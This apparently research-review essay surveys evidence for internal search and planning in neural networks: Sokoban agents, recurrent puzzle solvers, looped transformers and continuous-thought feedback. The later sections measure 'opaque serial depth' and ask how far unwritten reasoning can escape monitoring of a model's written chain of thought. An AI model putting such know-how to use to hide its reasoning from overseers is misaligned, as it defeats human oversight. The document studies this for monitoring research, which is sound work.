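General-purpose search, as Wentworth describes it, accepts a wide range of goals. The graph networks accept a new goal with every input, and one trained network can find a route to any point in almost any graph of a suitable size. But every goal has the same form: reach a named point. Many other problems can be put in that form. Saparov and colleagues turned the links into sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" and the routes into proofs. The networks learned this version in much the same way, but each had to be trained from scratch. A network that could use one search mechanism for both mazes and proofs would also need to translate each problem into a form the mechanism can use.

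Leela's network has no input for a goal. The goal of winning is built into its weights, so a user can't switch it to losing as quickly as possible or always keeping its queen. Its look-ahead might be useful for such goals, since the heads that track piece movements would still apply, but the parts that evaluate and select moves would need retraining. Chess960 doesn't test whether the network can pursue other goals, because it changes where the pieces start but not what counts as winning.

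The rhyming model is the easiest to redirect. After the researchers inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in that word, which it had not chosen itself. This doesn't require search, because an amortised policy can also take a goal as input. Training on text in which lines lead naturally to their last words could teach a model which words tend to come before "green", without any comparison of possible lines. A better test would give one network an unfamiliar kind of goal that requires an unfamiliar sequence of steps, then check whether changing its internal estimate of where each option leads changes its choice.

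## Does search improve when the steps can be repeated?

Networks can carry out a short search in one forward pass, but researchers haven't found one that completes a long search in one pass when each step depends on the result of the previous one. A system can take more steps through recurrence or by writing down what it has tried. Researchers have tested both on puzzles, because they can make a puzzle longer without changing its rules and see whether extra steps help.

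### An agent that plays better after waiting

In the game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner loses the level. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built a recurrent network to play the game. The network has three layers, each with its own memory for every square of the grid. Before each move, the signal goes through the three layers three times, which makes nine layers of processing. The memory then carries over to the next move.

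Guez and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding progress and penalizing delay. They gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 percent of new levels. An earlier design with a built-in mechanism for simulating future moves solved 84 percent.

The best behavioural evidence of planning came when Guez and colleagues blocked the agent's first moves, up to ten of them, so that the network kept running while the board stayed the same. This raised its success rate on harder levels by about 5 percent. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the grid, did not improve with the extra steps, so recurrence alone is not enough.

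In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar agent and studied how the extra time affected its play. Six blocked moves added 4.7 percent to its success rate, and levels with long solutions gained most. The agent solved some levels only with the extra time. Without it, the agent pushed its first box on those levels onto a target about four moves too early, which can trap the other boxes.

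The agent also sometimes delayed on its own by walking in a circle at the start of a level and returning to the same square without touching a box, although every step carried a small penalty. Forcing it to wait for six moves first removed about 75 percent of these early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. Those agents stood still more and walked in circles less, but the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant. The circles therefore seem to be mostly a way of getting more processing time, which training rewarded because it prevented fatal mistakes.

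### Reading the plan and changing it

Better play after a delay could have causes other than planning, so in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside the network. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's memory than when given the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to wait for five moves, these routes became more accurate predictions of what it later did.

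Bush and colleagues then changed the plan to see whether the agent would follow the new one. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then altered the agent's memory to mark the squares on the short route as places it would never go and the start of the long route as the way ahead. When they did this in the third layer, the agent took the long route in 99 percent of cases. In levels where the choice was how to push a box, similar changes worked in 81 percent of cases. Random changes of similar size worked in 28 and 4 percent of cases, respectively.

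These levels were simple and built for the experiment. On standard difficult levels, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) could redirect a box in a chosen direction about half the time. The success rate was 82.5 percent if they counted any direction that did not obviously ruin the level. The agent often returned to a better plan once they stopped interfering, which suggests that it keeps revising its plan as it plays.

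### How a plan grows and how the network abandons it

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain much of the mechanism. They found that the network stores its plan in a form simple enough to read without probes. Each layer's memory consists of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed right. Other channels represent pushes in other directions or the agent's own movements. They classed 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the plan.

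To check this, they erased what those 59 channels had stored from earlier rounds, leaving only what the network could work out afresh from the board. The success rate fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, and to 37 randomly chosen plan channels, by 41.3 percent.

The network builds the plan by applying small learned filters that each combine the numbers on a square and its neighbours. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and its target is square 5. The finished plan marks squares 1 to 4 "right".

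1. Filters that respond to boxes and targets make the first marks. "Right" appears on square 1, where the box stands, and on square 4, because a box there would need one more push.
2. Other filters copy each mark to the next square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Square 2 gets its mark from square 1, and square 3 gets its mark from square 4, so the two halves meet.
3. Weaker filters turn a mark for one direction into a mark for another on a neighbouring square. Because they are weaker, a path usually turns only where it cannot continue straight on.
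4. Targets and walls add negative numbers that cancel any marks spilling past them.
5. If a path runs into an obstacle, the filters that extended it carry the negative number back along it. This erases the last few steps and lets another route develop.
6. Where two paths conflict, the one with the stronger marks suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the fifth step as a form of backtracking. Bush and colleagues had already noticed in their probes' predictions that several paths grew at once, from both ends.

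This comes close to meeting the four-part test for search, since the network holds competing paths, obstacles count against some of them, and the survivors determine its moves. However, the 2024 study had found no sign that the network held two complete plans at once or estimated how good each one was. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly. The later account may explain why, because if pieces of path compete square by square, the network need never compare two finished plans. The process is more like the spread of activity along a curve in the visual cortex, but with bad routes dying out, than like a chess program examining one position after another.

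### How much of this needs the loop?

As a control, the 2024 study used a feedforward network that keeps nothing from one move to the next. A probe could read future box movements from this network about as accurately as from the recurrent one. The feedforward network's plan improved from layer to layer within a single pass, but not from move to move. A network therefore doesn't need recurrence to form a plan in Sokoban.

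The recurrent network solved 76.6 percent of medium-difficulty levels, while the feedforward network solved 59.4 percent despite having more than twice as many parameters. But the medium levels favour networks that use memory, because Guez and colleagues created them by discarding every level that a small network could solve with its memory wiped before each move. On levels that were not filtered this way, the recurrent network solved 99.3 percent and the feedforward network 97.9 percent.

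Guez and colleagues also compared three layers used three times with nine separate layers used once. On medium levels, the nine separate layers learned more slowly but eventually reached 94 percent, against 91.5 percent for the repeated layers. Both versions kept a memory between moves, so the comparison tests only repetition within a move. That repetition saved parameters but didn't improve play. The memory between moves seems more important. With nine layers per move, waiting for six moves adds up to 54 sequential layers to the recurrent network's planning. Waiting adds nothing to the feedforward network's planning, because it starts again at each move.

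Even the recurrent network solves fewer levels than a conventional search program given plenty of time. On the hardest levels, the version with nine separate layers solved 80 percent in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small recurrent network solved 94 percent but took ten hours.

### Longer mazes and longer runs

A network that has learned a step it can repeat should be able to solve larger problems by running for longer. Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) by training recurrent networks on small mazes and other puzzles, then giving them larger ones and more repetitions. The extra repetitions helped up to a point. In *Random Recursive Models*, Mohamud and Ravanelli (2026) call the drawback overthinking, meaning that a network's answers get worse if it runs for much longer than it did in training.

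Arpit Bansal and colleagues proposed two remedies in 2022. They fed the maze back into the network at every repetition so that the network could not gradually lose information about it. They also varied the starting point and number of repetitions in training, which discouraged the network from learning a routine that depended on a particular number of repetitions. Networks trained on mazes 9 squares wide could then solve mazes 59 squares wide.

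One of the clearest advantages of a loop is that the network can run more steps on a larger maze, whereas a feedforward network has a fixed number of layers. But a long run doesn't prove that the problem needed a long chain of steps. A maze 59 squares wide has at most 3,481 squares, so the doubling method could in principle take only 12 rounds to find which squares are connected. These networks need many more rounds because their filters pass information only between neighbouring squares.

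Brandon Knutson and colleagues argued in 2024 that such networks have not learned a correct general method. Networks that could handle larger mazes had more trouble with mazes that contained loops, which were absent from the training mazes.

The Sokoban agent also has limits. Taufeeque and colleagues tested it on simple levels in which the only route zigzags from one side to the other. It solved every size up to 15 by 15 but failed at 16 by 16 and above, however long it waited. On another level, it succeeded when it waited for up to 16 moves but failed when it waited for 32 or more.

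More steps could not fix the zigzag levels, but stronger filters might have. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues made the filters that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, and the agent solved a 40 by 40 level after training only on 10 by 10 boards. Long plans had apparently been fading before the network could complete them. A loop removes the fixed limit on the number of steps, but the network must also preserve its state from one step to the next, and training on short problems does not guarantee that.

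### Small networks that rework their answers

In 2025, two small recurrent networks did well on puzzles that much larger language models had failed to solve. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters and two recurrent modules, one of which updates more slowly than the other. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, simplified the design and has 5 to 7 million parameters.

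TRM starts with a puzzle x, a provisional answer y and a working state z. As Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2026), in *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models*, set it out, the same small network f updates both:

z ← f(x + y + z), several times, and then y ← f(y + z).

The whole cycle then repeats with the new answer. In training, the model goes through this outer loop up to 16 times for each puzzle and receives a correction after every round.

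Mohamud and Ravanelli tested how much of this structure mattered. Their Random Recursive Model (RRM) has a small set of layers, usually two, and picks one at random for each step. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of abstract puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, and it allows two attempts.

| Model | Hard mazes | Extreme Sudoku | ARC-AGI-1 |
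|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 74.5% | 55.0% | 40.3% |
| TRM | 85.3% | 87.4% | 44.6% |
| RRM, run as in training | 82.9% | 87.2% | 47.4% |
| RRM, run for longer | 87.1% | 89.2% | no gain |

Since random order works about as well as a designed schedule, the hierarchy in HRM and TRM can't be essential. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, reached a similar conclusion about HRM in August 2025. When it replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score stayed within about 5 percentage points. The outer loop made much more difference, and reworking the answer once added 13 points.

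But the loop may be more useful in training than in solving a new puzzle. When Mohamud and Ravanelli cut the number of outer rounds on ARC-AGI-1 from the 32 used in training to 2, the score fell only from 47.4 to 45.8 percent. A model that needed a long chain of dependent steps to find each answer should have lost far more. When they trained the model without the repeated corrections, it memorised the Sudoku training puzzles and did poorly on new ones.

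Mazes and Sudoku benefited more from extra steps. Running the maze model for 24 steps instead of 16 raised its score by about 4 points, with no further training. Trying many paths and choosing among the results added more. In a test on 1,000 extreme Sudoku puzzles, random noise sent the model down 100 different paths for each puzzle, and a component trained to judge answers picked the most promising result. Accuracy rose from 87.2 to 99.5 percent. Each path was also allowed twice as many outer rounds as usual, so the choice among paths may not account for the whole gain. This is search in the ordinary sense, with many candidates and a way to choose among them, but an experimenter had to add it from outside the model.

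Attempts to transfer the design to language models have not gone smoothly. Rauba and colleagues adapted TRM to write one character at a time and compared it with other networks that used the same number of block evaluations. On addition problems, an ordinary transformer with separate layers got 80 percent of characters right, and one that repeated a single block got 66 percent. Both were perfect at copying and reversing text. The adapted TRM scored between 10 and 12 percent on all three tasks, close to guessing. None of these tasks involves search, and the adaptation removed TRM's ability to carry its state from one run to the next, so the result raises doubts about this particular design but not about recurrence in general.

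### Search written out as text

A language model can also repeat steps by writing out one attempt at a problem and, if it fails, writing out another. Most training text omits failed attempts because people tend to publish only their solutions. In *Stream of Search* (2024), Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues tested whether it helps to keep the failed attempts in the training text. They used the game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 8, 6, 7 and 5 and a target of 50, a written search might start with 8 + 6 = 14, reach a dead end, then go back and try 8 × 6 = 48, 7 − 5 = 2 and 48 + 2 = 50.

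"Stream of Search" trained one transformer on searches produced by simple programs, mistakes included, and another only on the shortest correct solutions. The first solved about half of the new problems and the second about a quarter, even though many of the searches in the first model's training data never reached the target. After further training on its own successes, the first model also solved some problems that none of those programs had solved.

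These results show that a transformer can learn to search in text, but not that Countdown needs a long search. With four numbers, there are at most 6 × 4 = 24 ways to combine a first pair, 12 ways to combine a second and 4 ways to combine the last, so at most

24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152

complete attempts, each only three operations long. A network with enough room could check them all in parallel.

In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), Tian Qin and colleagues trained some models to write out a search with backtracking and others to write only a solution. The second group made many independent attempts, using the same total computation as the first. Independent attempts did better on Countdown, but backtracking did better on Sudoku. A likely reason is that backtracking helps most when later choices build on many earlier ones. A Countdown solution has only three steps, so a fresh attempt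 wastes little, whereas a Sudoku solver that starts again after every mistake discards many correct entries.

Large language models backtrack in text without special puzzle training, and reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, a 2025 study by Gandhi and colleagues, gave two small open models, Qwen and Llama, the same training on Countdown. Qwen improved much more. It already tended to check its work and abandon failing approaches, while Llama rarely did. When Llama was first trained on examples of these habits, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if the examples led to wrong answers. Learning how to search seems to have mattered more than seeing correct solutions.

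### How systematic is written search?

A search program keeps a record of what it has tried, so it doesn't repeat itself or miss a branch. Language models are less reliable. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) examined models' written reasoning and found them taking invalid steps, repeating earlier exploration and claiming conclusions they had not reached.

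Such lapses hardly matter on small problems but usually cause failure on large ones. If a model handles each necessary branching point correctly 95 percent of the time, it gets through 10 of them with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 and through 50 with probability 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08. A model that searches reasonably well but not systematically should therefore become much less accurate as puzzles get longer.

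In 2025, researchers disagreed about how to interpret such a fall. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles of increasing size. In each puzzle, accuracy dropped to zero beyond a certain size, and near that point the models began to write less, although they had not reached their length limit. Giving the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, made little difference.

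Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a paper written with the help of a language model, that long solutions could not fit into the space allowed and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The second objection is correct and serious. Under the puzzle's rules, six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, so the models received a score of zero on puzzles that nobody could solve.

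The objection about token limits is weaker. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs. If each move takes ten tokens, 12 discs need about 41,000 tokens, which fits within an allowance of 64,000, and 13 discs need about 82,000, which does not. But *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which repeated some of the tests, found that models still had trouble at around eight discs. On river-crossing puzzles that can be solved, the same study reported that models succeeded with more than 100 pairs.

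Even the failures that the criticism doesn't explain provide little evidence about search. A simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, so solving it tests careful execution. Ten discs require 1,023 moves, and a model that makes each move with 99.9 percent accuracy would complete them all correctly only 36 percent of the time. The models tested are also from 2025, and newer ones may be considerably more reliable.

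### Can text replace the loop?

One of Mohamud and Ravanelli's experiments comes close to testing whether recurrence adds anything once a model can write its steps. They trained transformers to fill in ordinary Sudoku puzzles one entry at a time, in the order a solving program would use, and the models could read their earlier entries. A network with eight separate layers completed 85.8 percent of the puzzles. Recurrent networks that took 16 steps per token completed 84.5 percent with two reusable layers and 86.0 percent with four. Doubling the steps per token therefore made almost no difference. But the recurrent networks had fewer parameters, and the order of the training data removed the hardest part of the search for all the networks, deciding which square to fill next.

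Current evidence suggests that recurrence helps search but is not necessary for it. Feedforward networks form plans in Sokoban, and transformers without internal loops search by writing text. Some form of repetition does seem necessary for problems that keep getting longer, and writing can provide it. Recurrence lets the Sokoban agent revise many parts of a plan at once, in a state far too large to write down at every step. A written search mostly makes one attempt at a time, but it leaves a record that the model can consult much later.

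Claude Opus 5, a large language model, scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's "Claude Opus 5", while the small recurrent networks still score below 50 percent. These scores don't show which approach is better, because the language model is vastly larger and learned from far more data.

A fair test would train three versions of one network on the same puzzles: one with separate layers, one that repeats its layers and one that writes out partial plans. All three would have the same number of parameters and use the same total computation, and the last two would be allowed the same number of serial steps. The experimenters would then test them on puzzles longer than any in training to see which version failed first. The puzzles should have no known shortcut, which rules out mazes and Countdown because they have shallow solutions. None of the experiments described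 here meets all these conditions.

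## What happens when language models are given recurrence?

Recurrence is rare in large language models mainly because it makes training slow. A standard transformer with 40 layers can process a training text of 4,096 tokens in 40 rounds, because each layer handles all the tokens at once. If the first layer at each token also needed the top-layer result from the token before, the computer would have to finish one token before starting the next. The same text would then take 40 × 4,096 = 163,840 rounds. The total arithmetic would hardly change, but most of the processors would be idle in any one round.

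Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026), in *The Recurrent Transformer*, describe two further problems. When a chip processes one token at a time, it spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory instead of calculating. In older recurrent networks, the training signal must travel back through every step between two distant words, and it can fade or grow out of control. In their design, each layer reads earlier tokens' results from its own output instead of from the layer below, so a chain of steps can run along one layer from token to token. Training is still sequential, but they rearranged the work so that it moves far less data. A six-layer version with 300 million parameters predicted text slightly better than a 24-layer standard transformer of the same size.

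Most developers of larger recurrent models have instead repeated the layers within each token.

### Repeating layers before each token

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it emits a token. Training stays parallel because all positions can go through the first pass together, then the second. A 40-layer block looped twice takes 80 sequential rounds, however long the text is. It is equivalent to an ordinary 80-layer transformer whose upper 40 layers have the same weights as its lower 40. With a fixed number of loops, a looped transformer can therefore solve only problems in TC0. A result that hasn't been written out as a token can still only move to higher layers, though there are now 80 layers instead of 40.

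The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer, which Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues proposed in 2018. It applied the same block repeatedly and learned when to stop at each position. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), by Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues, shows that a looped transformer can in theory reproduce a chain of thought without writing it down, using one loop for each token.

The largest number of loops in a language model of substantial size is much lower. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Two layers first turn the text into a set of vectors, e. A block of four layers, R, then updates an internal state s over and over:

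s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}).

Two final layers turn the last state into a prediction. With 32 loops, the depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model has only eight distinct layers. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could choose it after training.

More loops improved the model's scores, with diminishing returns. On ARC-Challenge, it scored 28.0 percent with 4 loops, 35.2 with 8, 37.7 with 16 and 38.2 with 32. Scores rose more on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model solved none of them with one loop, and between 35 and 42 percent with 32, depending on the marking method. It wrote out its steps on this test, so the loops added to its chain of thought rather than replacing it.

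Other looped models use far fewer repetitions. Ouro (Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repeats its whole stack four times. Two models from July 2026 run every layer twice. Loopie, from *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), repeats each layer before moving on to the next. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) presents a small model for office work and programming that goes through its whole stack before repeating it.

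| Model | Parameters | Repeated layers × loops | Total depth in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues' model | 3.5 billion | 4 × 32 | 132 |
| Ouro, larger version | 2.6 billion | 48 × 4 | 192 |
| Loopie, larger version | 20 billion | 27 × 2 | 54 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 4 billion | 22 × 2 | 44 |

The two models from 2026 are shallower than a large standard transformer with a hundred or so layers. Looping has made these small models deeper, but not deeper than ordinary models can be.

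### What is a loop worth?

Looping saves memory but not computation. Running 24 layers three times takes as much computation as running 72 different layers once, so a looped model should be compared with ordinary models that use similar computation, not only with those that have the same number of parameters. Geiping and colleagues' looped model used nearly as much computation in training as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. OLMo 2, an open model of that size, scored 59.5 percent on the MMLU knowledge test after the same number of training tokens, while the looped model scored 31.4 percent. On competition maths, the looped model scored 12.6 percent and OLMo 2 scored 5.7 percent. But the two models were trained on different texts, which could explain much of either gap.

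Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, removed that uncertainty by training three models on the same 310 billion tokens. One had 24 layers and up to four loops, one had 24 layers and no loops, and one had 72 separate layers. After three loops, the looped model is as deep as the 72-layer model. The table gives their scores out of 100.

| Test | 24 layers, no loops | 24 layers, 3 loops | 24 layers, 4 loops | 72 separate layers |
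|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 69.1 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 54.1 | 63.6 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 38.6 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 17.5 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 28.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 57.3 | 58.9 | 59.3 | 67.9 |

At equal depth, three loops did almost as well as 72 separate layers on maths and reading, but were nine points behind on HellaSwag. This would be expected if maths depends mainly on depth and knowledge mainly on parameters, since looping adds depth but not parameters. There is no sign that repeating a layer is better than adding a new one. The looped model also needed 1.4 times as much computation in training as the 72-layer model, because training always used all four loops.

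Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a number on the loss. They trained 116 models, most of them small, in a series that kept the depth at 20 layers and replaced more and more of the separate layers with loops. If N_once is the number of parameters that the model uses once and N_rec the number in a block that it repeats r times, the looped model predicts text as well as an ordinary one with

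N_once + r^0.46 × N_rec

parameters. With an exponent of 1, a loop would be as good as a new set of layers, and with an exponent of 0 it would be useless. At 0.46, a block that runs four times is worth 1.9 blocks but costs as much as four. A looped model with 410 million parameters therefore matched an ordinary one with 580 million, at the training cost of one with a billion. The exponent measures how well models predict ordinary text, so it could understate the value of loops for reasoning. It also depends on how developers train the loops. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues passed the training signal back through only the last eight loops, and shortcuts of this kind lowered the exponent to 0.38. A richer set of connections between loops raised it to 0.65.

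*SMELT* (2026) reports that looping the middle half of a model's layers twice reduces the computation needed to reach a given accuracy by 6.8 to 18.0 percent. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with Schwethelm and colleagues' result, because the models in *SMELT* are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many small networks. Adding more of these networks restores the parameters that looping removes and adds little computation. In Schwethelm and colleagues' models, nothing replaced those parameters.

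Gao and colleagues also report that Loopie beats a standard model when each training step takes the same time for both, but Loopie does about 42 percent more arithmetic per token in this comparison. It can do this in the same time because storing fewer layers frees memory, which lets the hardware process larger batches more efficiently.

Looped transformers may have an advantage on multi-hop questions that these averages don't show. A standard transformer may finish one hop in a layer above those that store the facts it needs for the next. A looped transformer runs those layers again on its next pass, so it can use the same stored facts for every hop. This follows from the design, but none of the comparisons above tested it.

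### Do extra loops add extra steps?

Adding loops to a model often stops helping early, even though more loops should let it follow a longer chain of reasoning if each loop carried out one step. Marchenko and colleagues trained a version with eight loops and found that the last four barely improved its predictions. They also converted Qwen3-1.7B, which had already been trained without loops, into a looped model. Running its layers again made its predictions slightly worse when nothing else was changed. Mixing the original token vector back in before each pass fixed this, but a third pass still gave almost no improvement over the second. Nanbeige4.2-3B's developers likewise report that going beyond two passes brought only marginal gains, slowed training and made it less stable.

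Instability is the more serious obstacle to long loops. Repetition magnifies small errors in scale. If part of the internal state grows by 10 percent on each pass, it is 21 times as large after 32 passes, while a 10 percent shrinkage per pass leaves about 3 percent of it. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) compared networks that repeated six layers 6, 9 or 12 times and found that the training signal swung back and forth early on and that the internal state grew explosively at high loop counts. Zhu and colleagues had planned eight loops for Ouro but cut the number to four after sudden jumps in its training error. Geiping and colleagues' first large run stalled when the internal state became the same for every token.

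A model can also stop using its loops without anyone noticing. Ouro and the models from Marchenko and colleagues have a gate that learns how likely the model should be to stop after each pass. In some of Marchenko and colleagues' runs, the gate learned early on to stop after the first pass. The later passes then received no training signal, and the model kept learning as an ordinary transformer, with an error that looked normal throughout. Gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training, combined with a stronger penalty on a gate that favours one exit, prevented the problem.

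Many remedies for instability encourage the state to settle down as the loops go on. *Parcae* (2026) traces jumps in training error to large changes in the state on the last pass, and removed them by choosing the number of loops separately for each text instead of for a whole batch. A state that has settled is what one wants once a calculation is finished. But if it settles after three or four passes on every problem, later passes cannot be adding steps. (Average error is a coarse test of this, because most words in ordinary text are easy to predict and need few steps.)

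The number of passes a looped model makes before its prediction settles is not a simple measure of reasoning. Geiping and colleagues let their model stop at each token once another pass hardly changed its prediction. It stopped sooner on high-school maths questions than on questions about moral scenarios. If the number of passes reflected the number of reasoning steps, the maths questions should have needed more. The model did poorly on these tests overall, so it may have settled quickly on wrong answers to the maths questions.

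A better test needs a problem with a known number of steps. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) used almost exactly the cup puzzle, with five coloured balls that change owners. They trained small networks on lists of 2 to 10 swaps, with the looped networks running one loop per swap, then tested them on longer lists. On lists of 11 to 19 swaps, a network that repeated a single layer got all five balls right 90.6 percent of the time, compared with 28.1 percent for a network with seven separate layers that used about the same computation in training. On lists of 20 to 40 swaps, a larger looped network with a block of four layers scored 35.1 percent, and a network with 12 separate layers scored zero. On lists of 40 to 80 swaps, even the best looped networks did little better than guessing.

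Both kinds of network failed despite having enough depth. The looped one had a pass for every swap, and the 12-layer one had room for the six rounds of pairing that 40 swaps require. The looped network had learned a step that it could reuse only to a limited extent. How Jung and colleagues presented the list mattered as much as the loop. When they added labels for each token's absolute position, the single-layer network's score on 11 to 19 swaps fell from 90.6 to 18.0 percent, presumably because the step it had learned depended on positions it had seen in training. When they spelled out each swap in several words instead of using a single token, the network got almost none of the longer lists right. Language models have to read swaps in words, so a loop may not generalise in ordinary text.

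### Feeding the internal state back

A loop within each token starts afresh at the next token, so to carry unwritten work forward without a break, a model has to pass its internal state from one token to the next. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues proposed a way to do this called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Where the model would normally write a reasoning step, it feeds its last hidden vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. It can do this several times before it returns to writing text. In a 40-layer model, ten of these continuous thoughts allow a chain of 400 layers without any text written in between.

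The vectors need not resemble words. In a standard model, choosing a token interrupts the training signal, so training cannot finely adjust what one forward pass sends to the next. Continuous thoughts avoid this interruption, so training can reshape the vectors into whatever form is most useful to the next pass, even if people can't interpret them. This is partly why Sheffield and colleagues class continuous thoughts as unreadable. Each thought must also be computed after the one before it, which brings back the problem of slow training.

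The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2026, feeds back both the token and the vector. Let e_t be the vector for the token just written and h_{t−1} the top-layer vector from which the model chose it. The next forward pass starts from

u_t = (W_H h_{t−1}) ⊙ σ(W_G e_t),

where W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The hidden vector supplies the content, and the token determines how much of each entry gets through. Wang and colleagues chose this form because they thought that a simple sum might let the model ignore the hidden vector, though small experiments with sums showed no sign of that. The extra work is less than 1 percent of a forward pass.

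Training on this formula directly would require processing each text one token at a time. Wang and colleagues instead run the whole text through the model several times, processing all its tokens in parallel on each pass.

1. The first pass is an ordinary one and produces a top-layer vector for each word.
2. In the second pass, the input for "sat" combines that word with the first-pass vector for "cat".
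3. In the third pass, the input for "sat" uses the second-pass vector for "cat", which already contains something of the first-pass vector for "the".

After k passes, the result at one word has travelled k − 1 words forward. To limit computation, Wang and colleagues used the ordinary single pass for the first three-quarters of training. In one run of a billion-parameter model, 22 percent of the batches had two passes and 3 percent had three. The three-pass batches kept the feedback stable for at least 30 rounds; without them, it became unstable when it ran for longer than in training.

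At a billion parameters and up to 400 billion tokens, these models matched or approached standard ones that had trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and on some measures twice as much. The mixture of passes described above comes to

0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28

passes per token, so part of the saving in text went on extra computation. The models also tended to write shorter reasoning, as one would expect if they kept some intermediate results in the vectors. This effect depended on the training and the prompt, and Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

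A standard transformer with L layers already has a path through T × L layers when it writes T tokens, because each token is fed back as input. In the full-bandwidth transformer, feeding back the vector keeps the total depth the same but lets the path bypass the text. With 40 layers and feedback over 1,000 tokens, a chain of unwritten steps can be 40,000 layers long instead of 40. The model still writes a token at every step, but the token need not contain any information about the intermediate results in the vector.

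A model may not use such a long path even if it is available. Training with three passes teaches the model to carry information across two tokens. It does not directly reward carrying an unwritten calculation across hundreds of tokens, although some information might survive that far because the feedback is stable. The design removes a limit on unwritten reasoning, but the billion-parameter results are not evidence of long hidden chains. Training for longer chains would take a lot of compute, since each extra pass requires another run through the text.

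### A loop that people can mostly read

Some models feed back information that is easier to interpret than a raw vector. DiffusionGemma, a 2026 model from Google DeepMind, works on a whole block of text at once. It starts with random tokens, predicts a better token for every position, keeps the high-confidence predictions and tries again, up to 48 times per block. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens and one vector for each position. This vector is an average of the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. If it gives "cat" a probability of 60 percent and "dog" 40 percent, the vector is 0.6 times the one for "cat" plus 0.4 times the one for "dog".

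In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation without a readable step. The matching version of Gemma 4, which writes one token at a time, has a depth of at most 21,235 operations. If nobody can read what DiffusionGemma passes between rounds, all 48 rounds form one chain, and its depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of Gemma 4. If people can read it, each round counts separately, and the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so the higher figure would typically be about a third as large.

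To find out which figure is closer to the truth, they restricted each vector to the eight most likely tokens, or to those with a probability above 3 percent. Neither restriction lowered the model's scores on tests of maths, science and programming. Most tokens above 3 percent were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one, or words with similar meanings. Between rounds, DiffusionGemma therefore seems to pass little that a person could not read. In separate tests, its written reasoning was about as useful for monitoring as Gemma 4's.

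This supports the lower figure for DiffusionGemma but not for latent reasoning in general. Engels and colleagues point out that averaging the token vectors pushes the information towards real words, and that a different design or extensive reinforcement learning could make the intermediate states much less readable. Even someone who can read these states may not be able to follow the argument. Words late in the block can influence earlier ones, and any word can change in any round, so the order of the reasoning may not match the order of the text. Sheffield and colleagues' stricter rule does not count mixtures of tokens as readable, so the higher figure would apparently apply under that rule.

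### How deep is Astra?

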